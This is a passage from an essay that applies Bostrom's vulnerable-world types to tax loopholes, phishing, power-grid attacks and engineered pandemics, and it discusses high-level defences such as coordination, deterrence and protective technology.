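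| Tax and financial rules | Some of them | Yes, if legislators agree | Years | Until someone finds a similar route |
| People's judgement | Common tricks | Hardly, by training | No clear end | Attackers adapt |

The software evidence carries over best to DNA screening, which is itself software, and worst to human bodies and judgement. Where it doesn't carry over, Bostrom's four types help separate weaknesses that could devastate a civilisation from those that are only expensive. Nobody will stop all phishing or close every tax loophole, but a world with both can still function. Loopholes resemble Type 2b, in which many actors each do slight damage, but their total damage is far below Bostrom's threshold. The remedy in both cases is coordination, and the exemptions from the minimum tax show how easily coordination weakens.

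An attack on a power grid is closer to Type 2a if only a powerful state could carry it out on a large enough scale. Such a state may hold back if it fears retaliation, or if the grid has enough spare transformers that an attack would achieve little. Defenders can therefore work on the attacker's incentives while they wait for the transformers. They can't prepare this way for a Type 0 vulnerability, because nobody knows about the danger until the accident happens.

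An engineered pandemic is the clearest candidate for Type 1, since a small group might one day be able to start one and some people might want to. Besides restricting the materials and watching the people who might misuse them, society could use protective technology, which can also close a vulnerability in Bostrom's sense. If clean air and broad medicines became good enough and common enough to stop most outbreaks, they would close much of this one, even though human bodies would be as easy to infect as before.
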